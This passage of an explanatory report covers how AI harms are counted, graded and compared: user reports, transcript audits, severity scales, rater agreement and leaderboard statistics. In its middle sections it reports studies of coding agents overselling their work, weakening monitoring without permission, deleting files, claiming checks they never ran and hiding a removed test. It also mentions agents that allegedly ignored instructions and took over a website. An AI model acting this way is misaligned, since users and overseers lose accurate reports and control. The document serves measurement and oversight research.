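|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 reports (risk 1.70) | 16,425 reports (risk 1.98) |
| Everyone refused | 519 reports (risk 1.65) | 9,977 reports (risk 1.89) |
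| Mostly people with weak finances | 403 reports (risk 1.65) | 4,629 reports (risk 1.76) |

The test found groups that had suffered more harm, even when most complaints came from people the lender had good reason to refuse. With a stricter limit, it found worse-affected groups but took far longer. Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low limit and raising it, which this kind of test allows without new data.

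A faster, less rigorous test did worse. In the least favourable simulation, with a limit of 1.6, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The proof allows this because one group's report-to-incidence ratio in that simulation was 2.7 times the average, so the proof guarantees a relative risk of only 0.6 (1.6/2.7). The tests can show that a group sends more than its share of reports, but the conclusion that it also suffers more harm depends on the analyst's assumed limit.

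### Who could have reported

There are public records of who received vaccines and mortgages, but not of who used chatbots. OpenAI knows which accounts used ChatGPT last month, and a hospital knows which doctors used its AI scribe. But a charity or regulator that collects complaints about ChatGPT has to guess how many users are under 25, live in India, or ask about medicines.

A moderate error in the guess about a group's share of users can invalidate the finding. In the earlier example, people under 25 made up 20% of users and sent 35% of reports. If they actually make up 30% of users, their over-representation falls from 1.75 to about 1.17. With the same limit of 1.25, the relative risk is then at least 0.93, so the reports no longer show extra harm.

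A survey could supply the missing shares, but evaluators also have to choose whether to count people or conversations. Most people have had a similar number of vaccine doses, whereas one person may ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month while another talks to it for six hours a day. If young people make up 20% of users but have 40% of the conversations, and their share of reports falls between those figures, they are over-represented per person and under-represented per conversation. The per-person comparison shows whether young people suffer more harm, but only the per-conversation comparison could show whether the chatbot treats them worse.

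A developer could solve much of this problem by publishing monthly counts of users and conversations by age band, country and broad topic, which would reveal no individual conversation. Outsiders could then apply the bound to their own reports and debate the value of *b* openly.

### What people post about ChatGPT

Without such figures, outsiders can at least follow what people choose to discuss. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Software identified recurring topics, a language model assigned posts to each one, and the researchers tracked each topic's share of the posts. They also checked whether these trends changed near twelve major model releases.

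Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about emotional attachment to it began to increase almost immediately after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers also designed PuLSE, a method for monitoring posts as they arrive. It could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue and about half a year before the flattering update.

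The study cannot give the prevalence of emotional attachment, because its denominator is the number of posts. People tend to post about what is new or upsetting. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, although people had hardly stopped programming with ChatGPT. It had probably become too ordinary to mention, or the discussion had moved to specialised forums. As with the reporting odds ratio, one topic's share can also rise only because people have stopped posting about something else.

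Requests for help show how misleading a share could be. In January 2023, 61% of these posts asked how to use ChatGPT, and 17% complained that it was not working as expected. By November 2025, 26% asked how to use it and 32% complained. Dai and colleagues attribute the larger share of complaints to experienced users having firmer expectations. This is more plausible than ChatGPT having become nearly twice as unreliable, which is what someone would conclude by treating the share of complaints as a failure rate.

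Reddit's users are also younger, more male, whiter and better educated than the public. An industry study that Dai and colleagues cite gives a different impression from the posts, classifying only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as companionship or social and emotional issues. Both results can be right, since a small share of messages may matter a great deal to the people who send them. The forum was useful because it showed something changing in mid-2024 and gave researchers a reason to look, but they would have needed ChatGPT's logs to find out how many people it affected.

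### Counting failures in transcripts

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both deception and action beyond what the user wanted. Like other catalogues of failures, it gives no rate.

Anyone with a random sample of transcripts can count both the failures and the sessions. In August 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, reported rates for about 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers had agreed to share, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff.

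The study measured "overselling", which occurs when an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the transcript supports. A language model, Claude Opus 5, graded each session using a detailed rubric. It identified the agent's claims about its work, compared each one with the record of what the agent had done, and judged whether the claim was misleading and, if so, whether the case was severe. Honest estimates did not count as overselling, nor did gaps that the agent admitted in the same message.

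The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Including milder cases, the figures are 34.7% and 5.7%. The study also found that agents weakened monitoring or review of their work without permission in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions, with 1.9% severe, and in 0.7% of Transluce's, with almost none severe.

The Alignment Index, which Arena (2026) introduced in October, is larger, comparing 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which members of the public gave agents real work. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Arena found that even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

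If the sessions were evenly divided, each model would have about 3,300. For a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions, the margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point. That is small enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, but not from a 1.2% rate.

### Why the rates differ

Transluce used the same rubric and judge on both sets of sessions, so the gap between 1.8% and 0.1% must come mainly from the sessions themselves. Neither rate is an estimate for coding agents in general. According to Tang and colleagues, SWE-chat's logs date from January to April 2026, and Claude models wrote nearly 95% of the responses. The developers had opted in to public logging, which favours early adopters and leaves out most private company work. Transluce's staff probably gave their agents different tasks and instructions.

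A few people can also dominate a large sample. A single SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened monitoring, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules for code review that agents could break. Without that user's logs, the 1.9% rate could have been closer to 1%. The usual margin of error assumes that sessions are independent, so it would not account for one user's influence.

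Arena's sessions come from a different population again. In one week of its agent traffic, Arena classified 17.5% of tasks as writing code and 8.9% as debugging it. Research, planning, work on images and video, and writing documents each made up roughly a tenth. The task affects which false claims an agent is likely to make, since an agent that summarises web pages has no test suite to misreport and one that writes software is unlikely to invent a quotation. The index covers both false claims and deleted files, so its scores cannot be compared with Transluce's 1.8% for overselling.

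Comparing studies of the same population helps show how the definition and the judge affect the rate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, also used SWE-chat. They drew 500 sessions at random, selected one of the agent's reports on its work from each session where they could, and kept 435 reports for analysis. One researcher compared every claim with the record of the session, and a second verified the results. The researchers found that 162 reports (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

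| Study | Sessions | What counts | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 4,788 from SWE-chat | Overselling anywhere in the session | Claude Opus 5 | 34.7% of sessions |
| Transluce | 3,627 of its own | The same | Claude Opus 5 | 5.7% of sessions |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 from SWE-chat | A false or unsupported claim in one report | Two researchers | 37.2% of reports |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574, including SWE-chat | Misreporting that the developer objected to | GPT-5.4 | About 18 cases per 100 sessions |

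The two SWE-chat rates, 34.7% and 37.2%, measure different things, so their similarity does not confirm either one. Transluce's judge searched whole sessions, while Yang and colleagues read one report from each. A session may contain several reports, so applying Yang and colleagues' standard to whole sessions would presumably give a higher rate. They also counted wrong explanations of why a program had failed. In one of their cases, an agent added four new files to a list of six pending tasks and reported that there were now 14. Transluce's rubric is stricter about testing. Under it, an agent oversells if it claims something works without trying it, whereas Yang and colleagues did not treat the absence of a test as enough by itself. The two methods may well have flagged different sessions.

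The same judge model can produce different rates when given different instructions. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in the sampled reports. With a simple request, it caught 60% of the false claims that the researchers had identified, and 79% of its flags were right. With detailed guidance on the kinds of false claim to look for, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were right. Because wrong flags partly offset missed claims, the count would have been about a quarter below the researchers' own with the simple request and about 4% below with the detailed guidance.

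False positives matter most when failures are rare. Severe overselling occurred in about 86 of the 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions would have produced about 47 false cases. Transluce tried to prevent this by checking severe cases by hand while it developed the rubric, and by having a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue that the agent had done nothing wrong. It also labelled a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, which will have excluded some real cases.

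Human checks would also help detect bias in the judge. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Transluce's judge was a Claude model, and most of the work it judged in SWE-chat came from other Claude models. Arena's finding concerns a choice between answers, and a judge that follows a rubric may be less biased. But any leniency would have lowered the rates, and readers could not detect it from the rates alone.

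Despite these problems, transcripts are clearly better than reports for estimating how often a known type of failure occurs. People can measure the judge's errors by reading a sample of the same sessions, but they can't tell from reports how many users didn't report the failure.

### Matching reports to an audit

Nobody has yet matched the reports about one product to a random audit of the same traffic. Such a study would measure the quantity that Dai and colleagues had to assume, and it would need fewer transcripts than one might expect.

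Suppose that a chatbot has a million conversations in a month and its users file 1,200 reports, each about a different conversation. The company draws 5,000 conversations at random. Experts score those and the 1,200 reported ones against the same rubric, without knowing which are which. If 500 of the random conversations contain a failure, there were about 100,000 failures in the month. If the experts uphold 900 of the reports, then

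**share of failures reported = upheld reports / estimated failures = 900 / 100,000 = 0.9%**

The margin of error on the number of failures is about 8%, so the true share lies between roughly 0.8% and 1%. The random sample alone could not provide this figure, because it would contain only about six of the reported conversations. The study would also show that a quarter of the reports were mistaken by the experts' standard.

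The company could repeat the calculation for each age group, language and type of failure. If people under 25 reported 1.1% of their failures and everyone together reported 0.9%, the company could use those figures to estimate *b* instead of guessing, after a similar check on mistaken reports. It could also repeat the audit after a model update or a burst of publicity to see how quickly the shares change. If they were stable, the company could publish them, and outsiders could use them to calculate multipliers for estimating failures from reports, as epidemiologists do for food poisoning.

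The reports would improve the audit in return. A model judge could also score the reported conversations, and any failure the experts upheld but the judge missed would reveal a gap in the rubric. The reports and the audit would both miss some harms, such as when a wrong dose looks correct on the screen and makes somebody ill a week later.

Yang and colleagues came closest to this design. Besides the random sample, they studied 297 cases in which a user challenged an agent's account of its work and the agent conceded. Most of the false claims in these cases overstated what the agent had achieved. Users can often catch that kind of claim by running the program, whereas a wrong explanation of a bug is harder to spot. But the researchers collected the two sets separately and kept material from their earlier work out of the random sample, so the sets can't be used to calculate what share of false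 reports users caught.

SWE-chat is public, so another team could estimate with fairly little work how often developers object to an agent's false reports. The team would draw a fresh random sample, identify the false reports, and read on to see whether the developer objected. If developers objected to 40 of 160 false reports, the share would be 25%, give or take about 7 points. This estimate would miss developers who corrected the code without objecting, which Tang and colleagues think is common for small programming errors. Typing "that's still broken" to an agent takes much less effort than filling in a form, so the share of failures reported to an AI company or a regulator would probably be far lower.

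## How severity can be measured

Counting failures does not show how bad they were. Suppose an AI scribe writes 50 milligrams in a patient's notes after the doctor said 5. The doctor may correct the note before anyone acts on it. If not, the same mistake might make the patient ill for a day, put them in hospital for a week or kill them.

People disagree about who or what should decide how bad a failure is. The person affected knows what happened to them, but may not know what the same failure could have done to somebody else. A user may also be delighted with a chatbot that has convinced them they are a prophet. Experts can judge what might have happened, but they often disagree. Outcomes such as death or a hospital stay are easier to check than opinions, but they come late and depend partly on luck.

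### Four parts of severity

Part of the trouble is that "severity" covers the harm done, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, and how much worse it could have been. Here are some invented failures:

| Failure | Harm done | Can anyone undo it? | People affected | What could have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scribe writes ten times the right dose, and the doctor corrects it | None | Nothing to undo | 0 | A death |
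| A chatbot persuades someone to stop taking their medicine | A relapse | Partly | 1 | A death |
| A coding agent deletes the only copy of a firm's customer records | A large financial loss | No | Thousands | Much the same |
| A chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum | A wasted trip | No, but it hardly matters | Hundreds | Much the same |

The wrong dose is the least severe of the four if raters judge the harm it did, but among the worst if they judge the harm it could have done. Two raters who agreed on every fact could therefore give it a 1 and a 5 on the same five-point scale.

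### What existing schemes count

Other fields have already had to decide which of these parts to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the classification of harms that the database uses, which comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in the EU's AI Act.

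| Scheme | What counts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious" event in drug safety | Death; immediate danger of death; a new or longer hospital stay; lasting disability; a birth defect; another event that doctors judge important | Sometimes, if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for software | A score from 0 to 10 for how easily an attacker could use a flaw, and how far they could then read data, alter it or make it unavailable | The score depends only on what could happen |
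| CSET's AI Harm Taxonomy | Tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) and intangible harm, such as a violation of rights | Labelled separately |
| "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Not included |

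Drug regulators use "severe" to describe how intense an adverse event is, and "serious" for any event that meets at least one criterion on a list. A mild heart attack is therefore serious, while a severe headache usually isn't. Most of the criteria are matters of fact, such as whether the patient went into hospital, so the person reporting has less to judge. But the list only separates serious events from the rest, so a night in hospital and a death each count as one serious event.

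The software score does have degrees of severity. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets any stranger on the internet read, alter and block all of a program's data scores 9.8. If the stranger could only read the data, the flaw would score 7.5. The basic score doesn't include how many people use the program, so a flaw can score the same whether it exposes ten people or ten million. The score is also based on what an attacker could do, and the scribe case involved no attacker.

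Classifying incidents by type of harm does not rank them by severity either. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) sorts 1,331 incidents involving children. Its category for harm to property and finances has nine cases, including a companion robot that stopped working when its maker shut down and the use of AI to pressure minors into spending money.

### The EU definition in practice

The EU's definition leaves a lot open to interpretation, since "serious harm to a person's health" could mean one bad night or a permanent injury. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires companies to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10, and most other serious incidents within 15. The order presumably reflects urgency rather than severity, since few people would call a power cut worse than a death.

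Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Rules for certain high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and rules for those built into regulated products start in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The duty to report may have little effect before those dates.

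Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which in August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce. An early case showed that the threshold for reporting is unclear. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in May thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. OpenAI sent the Commission a report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) found that the event did not obviously fit the definition of a serious incident, since nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with chatter hardly counts as serious harm to property.

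Yet OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. So two companies with identical failures could report different numbers of serious incidents, and the one that reported more out of caution would look worse.

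Hennis also notes that the Act doesn't mention near misses. But under the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025, developers should consider them when they reassess risks. Near misses matter a lot in user reports, because a physician who complains that a scribe wrote the wrong dose has usually caught the mistake already. Counting only outcomes would discard most of the hospital's evidence about medicines.

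### Lessons from more than 750 incidents

The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm", such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, as well as harm. The database also keeps a separate list of "issues", which Paeth and colleagues call "incidents waiting to happen". In a review of more than 750 incidents, they found that editors often struggle to decide what counts as one incident, let alone how severe it was.

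In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Some were left with severe debts, and many children went into foster care. Editors of an incident database could record one enormous incident or a separate incident for each family. It is also unclear when the algorithm's faulty parts came into use, or when the harm ended, if it has. The database's average severity per incident would depend heavily on how the editors divided up the scandal.

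Repeated failures raise a similar problem. If a translation program makes the same offensive error for thousands of people, editors can't write an entry for each case. Paeth and colleagues propose recording "variants", incidents that have the same cause and involve the same system as a known incident, and do similar harm. This keeps the list short, but someone still has to estimate how many variants there were.

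The severity of a harm is often unknown. News reports may omit how many people a system harmed, the company may have kept no logs, and it may be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. One of the database's classifications handles this uncertainty by labelling each technical finding as known or potential, and by keeping the supporting passage and the annotator's reasoning. Severity fields could work the same way, with entries such as "between 1 and 500 people, from a news report", which is more useful than a confident "moderate".

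CSET repeatedly refined its definitions and examples, which reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it. Intangible harm was especially hard to label, because annotators often could not tell whether it had happened or only could have.

### Flagrant or consequential

In its study of coding agents, Transluce called a session severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or consequential. Flagrant misbehaviour is blatant and persistent, or comes with evidence of malicious intent. Consequential misbehaviour has significant effects, such as destruction that is hard to reverse or unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

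How badly an agent behaved and how much harm followed are two different quantities. In one session, an agent removed a test it had failed to convert, acknowledged this in its private reasoning, and told the user that the tests were converted. That conduct is the same whether the missing test would have caught a disastrous bug or no bug.

Suppose two agents each had 20 severe sessions in 1,000. The first told blatant lies that did no damage in 18 of them and deleted important files in the other two. For the second agent, those numbers were reversed. Both have a severe rate of 2%, but the first needs training in honesty, while the second needs tighter limits on what it can delete. Combining lies and damage with "or" makes sense for choosing which sessions a person should read. For comparing agents, Transluce would do better to publish the two counts separately, along with the number of sessions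 that had both.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* separately grades how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it went to conceal this. Both grades use four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Eighteen of the 44 incidents come from tests of the models' capabilities, so they probably harmed nobody. They can still score highly, because the grades measure what an agent was willing and able to do.

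### Whether raters agree

Agreement between raters is easy to overstate. If 95% of answers are harmless, two people who label every answer "harmless" without reading it will agree perfectly. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means raters disagree more than they would by chance. If raters disagree on 10% of answers and chance would produce 40% disagreement, alpha is 0.75. If chance would produce only 12.5% disagreement, the same 10% gives an alpha of 0.2. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on AI evaluation reported no statistic that corrects for chance.

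Agreement can be high when the replies being rated differ a lot. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of chatbots' replies on a five-point scale, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.80. It was 0.82 for GPT-4o's replies but 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. The most common disagreement was about whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, which hardly matters for severity. The disagreement in *PluriHarms* (2026) should worry a developer more. People rated harm from 0 to 100 and disagreed more about prompts designed to be of intermediate to high harm, which is probably the range where a line between moderate and severe would fall.

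*DisaBench* (2026) studied harms to disabled people. Its four raters agreed fairly well on whether a prompt was harmful (0.63) and less well on severity (0.43 to 0.56). One rater's median score for harm was 2 and another's was 4, so a rule such as "report everything above 3" would have produced very different numbers of reports from them. Yet these two raters put the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order. Asking which of two failures is worse may therefore work better than asking for a grade.

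Experts don't necessarily do better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated chatbot responses about mental health. For the severity of potential harm, alpha was −0.001. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between responses, was 0.19 for one expert and 0.41 for the average of all three. By the standard formula, a panel would need about 18 experts to reach 0.8.

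That formula treats disagreement as random error, but the experts' disagreement was not random. They disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, and they held different views of what a chatbot should do in such conversations. An average over 18 experts would be stable, but it would mainly reflect which schools of thought the organisers had invited.

Ordinary raters' severity scores also differ by demographic group. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image generated from the prompt "a person with schizophrenia". Young South Asian men scored it 1 (mostly not harmful), while some other groups, including millennial East Asian women, scored it 4 (completely harmful). *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asks raters separately about harm to themselves and to others, which would at least show whether a rater is reporting their own injury or imagining someone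 else's.

Users and experts have yet to rate the same real failures in a study large enough to show how far they differ. *DisaBench* cites earlier work that found that people close to a social group see harms against that group as more severe than outsiders do. This could mean that outsiders overlook real harm or that insiders overestimate it, and ratings alone can't show which.

### How weights decide the ranking

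Suppose that raters do agree, and that two models with the same number of uses produce these failures (the counts are invented):

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Total with weights 1, 10, 100 | Total with weights 1, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 190 | 120 |
| Model B | 40 | 5 | 2 | 290 | 75 |

Model B is worse by half with the first set of weights, and Model A is with the second. If a moderate failure counts as ten mild ones, the models tie when a severe failure counts as 50 mild ones. Someone who thinks a severe failure is 40 times as bad as a mild one should therefore prefer Model B, while someone who thinks it is 60 times as bad should prefer Model A. They disagree about how bad severe failures are, and more data on the two models will not settle that.

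Some comparisons don't need weights. Model A has more failures than Model B in total (100 against 47) and more that are at least moderate (10 against 7), but fewer that are severe (0 against 2), so their ranking depends on the weights. If Model B had no severe failures, it would do better on the first two counts and tie on the third, and it would rank higher under any weights that rise with severity. An evaluator should check whether one model leads or ties on every count before choosing weights, and should publish the counts at each level so that readers can apply their own weights.

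When weights are unavoidable, surveys can at least show whose judgments they reflect. Health researchers have set weights for illnesses partly by describing two people to members of the public and asking which is healthier. For chatbots, a survey could ask how many wrong dates people would accept to prevent one wrong drug dose. Patients, doctors and programmers might well give different answers. If they did, an evaluator could publish a separate ranking for each group.

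### Rare and grave failures

Under the weights of 1, 10 and 100, Model B's two severe failures contribute 200 of its 290 points. With one fewer severe failure, it would tie with Model A at 190. If the models were equally prone to severe failures, two such failures would still both come from the same model half the time. Weighting severe failures more heavily therefore also makes the ranking depend more on chance.

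Finding no severe failures in a sample doesn't rule them out. If a model has none in *n* independent uses, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Arena's Alignment Index has roughly 3,300 sessions per model, so a model with no severe failures there could still have one in every 1,100 sessions.

Comparing models is harder still. Suppose one model causes a grave failure once in a million conversations and another causes two. An evaluator would need about 23 million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would have to find nearly all the grave failures in them.

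Few outsiders could do that, so for the gravest harms it makes more sense to investigate each case than to rank models by the number of cases. Near misses can help because there are more of them. If a hospital's doctors correct 500 dangerous doses a year and miss one, the hospital can learn far more from the 500 about which medicines the scribe confuses. But the corrected mistakes may be the obvious ones. A doctor will notice 5,000 milligrams more readily than 15, so the hospital should check whether the missed mistakes resemble the corrected ones.

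### Harms that build up

Some harms build up over many conversations, so there is no single failure to grade. For example, a chatbot might praise a user's business idea every day for two months, and a judge might rate each conversation as mildly flattering. By the end, the user has left their job and spent their savings. If a mild failure has a weight of 1 and a severe failure has a weight of 100, the 60 conversations together count for less than one severe failure. A report form that requires a date for the incident wouldn't suit this user either, because the harm didn't happen on one date.

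A rate per conversation also doesn't show how harm is spread among people. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 seriously distorts the user's beliefs. If these conversations were spread at random, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 26% chance of at least one. If they were concentrated among a few vulnerable people, most users would have none and those few would have many. The rate is the same in both cases, but the second is probably much worse for the people affected.

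Researchers would need to follow people instead of conversations. With users' consent, they could link each person's conversations over several months and ask regularly about sleep, work, money and contact with friends. They would also need a comparison group, because heavy chatbot use may result from loneliness as much as cause it.

Even this does not work for harms that are spread too thinly. Paeth and colleagues discuss a report that YouTube showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. No viewer could have noticed this from their own recommendations, and it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. Finding the pattern requires comparing groups of viewers, and calling it severe requires a judgment about how polarisation affects a society.

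### Testing a severity scale

A scale is valid for setting priorities if the failures it rates as worse really do lead to more harm. An AI company or a hospital could test this with its own reports:

1. Draw 600 reports, with extra ones from those that look grave.
2. Ask the person affected what happened: whether they needed treatment, lost money, or could undo the damage. Ask separately how bad they think it was.
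3. Have at least three experts rate the harm done and the harm that could have happened, without seeing the user's rating.
4. After three months, ask someone who has seen none of the ratings to record the outcomes, using a list like the one in drug safety.
5. Check whether reports with higher ratings had worse outcomes, and whose ratings predicted them best.

If 30% of the incidents that users rated severe led to treatment or a large loss, compared with 5% of those they rated mild, users' ratings would be useful even if experts disagreed with them. If experts predicted outcomes well for medical advice but badly for emotional dependence, the company could use expert ratings only for medical advice.

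Raters should also see some reports twice, once in calm language and once in angry language, with the same facts. If they score the angry version higher, the scale is partly measuring how people write. A company using that scale may give fluent, angry complaints priority over one that mentions a hospital stay in half a sentence.

Outcomes are an imperfect standard because a high severity rating can change them. If a report looks grave, someone may call a doctor, and the patient may recover as a result. Researchers would have to record who received help and compare them with similar people who had already recovered or been harmed before anyone read their reports. Near misses cause no harm, so researchers could check those ratings against the outcomes of similar mistakes that nobody caught. If one in five uncorrected tenfold doses puts a patient in hospital, a corrected one deserves a high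 rating for potential harm, regardless of how the doctor who caught it felt at the time.

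## Whether results can be compared across users, tasks and model versions

A hospital that can grade the mistakes of its own AI scribe may want to know whether a rival product makes fewer. The comparison is difficult because different doctors use the rival product with different patients, and perhaps in an older version. Arena has a much larger version of this problem, because it combines a lawyer's vote on a contract with a student's vote on a poem to give each model a single score. A growing number of researchers doubt that the judgments of people who want different things can be measured on one scale.

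### What a score assumes

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one AI model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Arena stretches the scores to the range of Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, as *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes. On that scale,

**probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))**

| A's lead in points | A's chance of winning |
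|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model that leads another by 100 points is still predicted to lose more than a third of their contests. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 500 points to every score would not change them. Chatbot Arena therefore has to fix the scale by giving one model a set score. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), it gave Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, 1,114 points and measured the others against it.

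The formula requires that if A beats B two times in three, and B beats C two times in three, then A beats C four times in five. It also treats all voters as if they had the same odds of choosing A, so it counts any disagreement between them as noise around a shared ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* points out that the calculation also treats models as static and gives an old vote as much weight as a new one. Arena acknowledges in its technical notes that the standard score assumes votes drawn from one fixed distribution, and describes another version that updates as votes arrive from a changing distribution.

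### When groups disagree

Suppose people who like short answers choose Model A over Model B 70% of the time, and people who like long answers do so 20% of the time.

| Share of voters who like short answers | Votes for A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% | −35 points |
| 60% | 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55% | +35 points |

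Only the mix of users changed between the top row and the bottom one; each user's preferences and both models stayed the same. The middle row is perhaps the most misleading, because a reader would conclude that the models are equally good. Yet hardly anyone should be indifferent between them, since A leads by 147 points among people who like short answers and trails by 241 among the rest.

With three models, there may be no sensible order. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry formula gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50–50 split in every contest, when the actual split is two to one.

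Votes also leave out how much people care. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) lets each user get a different benefit from each model on each task, and shows that single votes need not reveal which model has the higher average benefit. To see why, suppose that 70% of users get slightly more from A, by 1 unit, and 30% get much more from B, by 4 units. On the original Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 1 means choosing the better model 73% of the time, and a gap of 4 means 98%. A then wins about 52% of the votes, although the average benefit favours B:

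0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

A probability cannot go above 100%, so a strong preference adds little more to the count than a fairly strong one. Asking the same person to compare the same two models many times on similar tasks would help show how strong the preference is, since someone who picks B 98 times in 100 presumably benefits more from it than someone who picks it 73 times. But Arena's visitors normally vote once and leave.

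### Separate rankings for separate people

Real groups seem to differ in this way. The professions in Scale's data preferred different models, and so did the age groups on Prolific's leaderboard. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) borrow a test for this problem, called local stability, from the theory of elections. In the usual form of the test, a top ten fails if at least a tenth of users prefer the same excluded model to every model on the list. Using Arena's data, they show that the Bradley–Terry ranking can fail this test. A site could fill its top ten with models the majority likes and leave out those a large minority prefers.

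Their alternative ranking gives much stronger guarantees of stability, but the number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. That is a lot to ask of someone who only came to try a prompt, though a paid panel could do it. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) instead recommends a small set of rankings, each for people with similar preferences, so that opposing preferences don't cancel out.

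It is hard to decide how finely to divide votes into groups, because each group needs enough votes of its own. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from a 50% one takes about 2,400 direct votes between the two models. Doing this separately for twenty groups would take 48,000 votes, and many groups would be too small to supply 2,400.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) computes a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between a user's Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall one was 0.043, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For individual users, it ranged from −0.55 to 0.75. The paper concludes that the overall ranking is essentially unrelated to a typical user's preferences.

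That would seriously undermine Arena if true, but noise could produce much the same result. Someone who casts 50 votes among 50 models sees each model about twice, and a ranking based on two contests per model is close to random even if the voter agrees with everybody else. The same 115 users' rankings also diverged much less from the overall order under the Elo system, which adjusts scores after each vote. *Personalized Benchmarking* suggests that the Bradley–Terry rankings may capture subtleties that Elo misses, but if taste were the main cause, both systems ought to show it. One check would be to split each user's votes in half at random and rank the models separately from each half. The user has unusual taste if the two rankings agree with each other but not with the crowd's, and too few votes if they disagree with each other.

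A model's rank can also vary by task. In its ranking of early December 2026, Arena (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra 12th of 76 models at completing tasks of all kinds and 7th of 69 on coding tasks. Part of that difference may come from the shorter list. Still, Arena has accepted the critics' view for rankings of AI agents. In August 2026 it wrote that a single leaderboard based only on performance was "no longer sufficient", and that people need to know which model is best for their own kind of task and what it will cost.

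### How few votes decide first place

Even if all voters shared the same preferences, the top of a ranking could depend on very few of them. Huang and colleagues, most of them at MIT, wanted to know how many votes somebody would have to remove to change the leading model. Trying every possibility is hopeless. As MIT News' *Study* explains, there are more than 10^194 ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000. Their method takes a shortcut:

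1. Calculate the scores from all the votes.
2. Pick the leader and a close rival.
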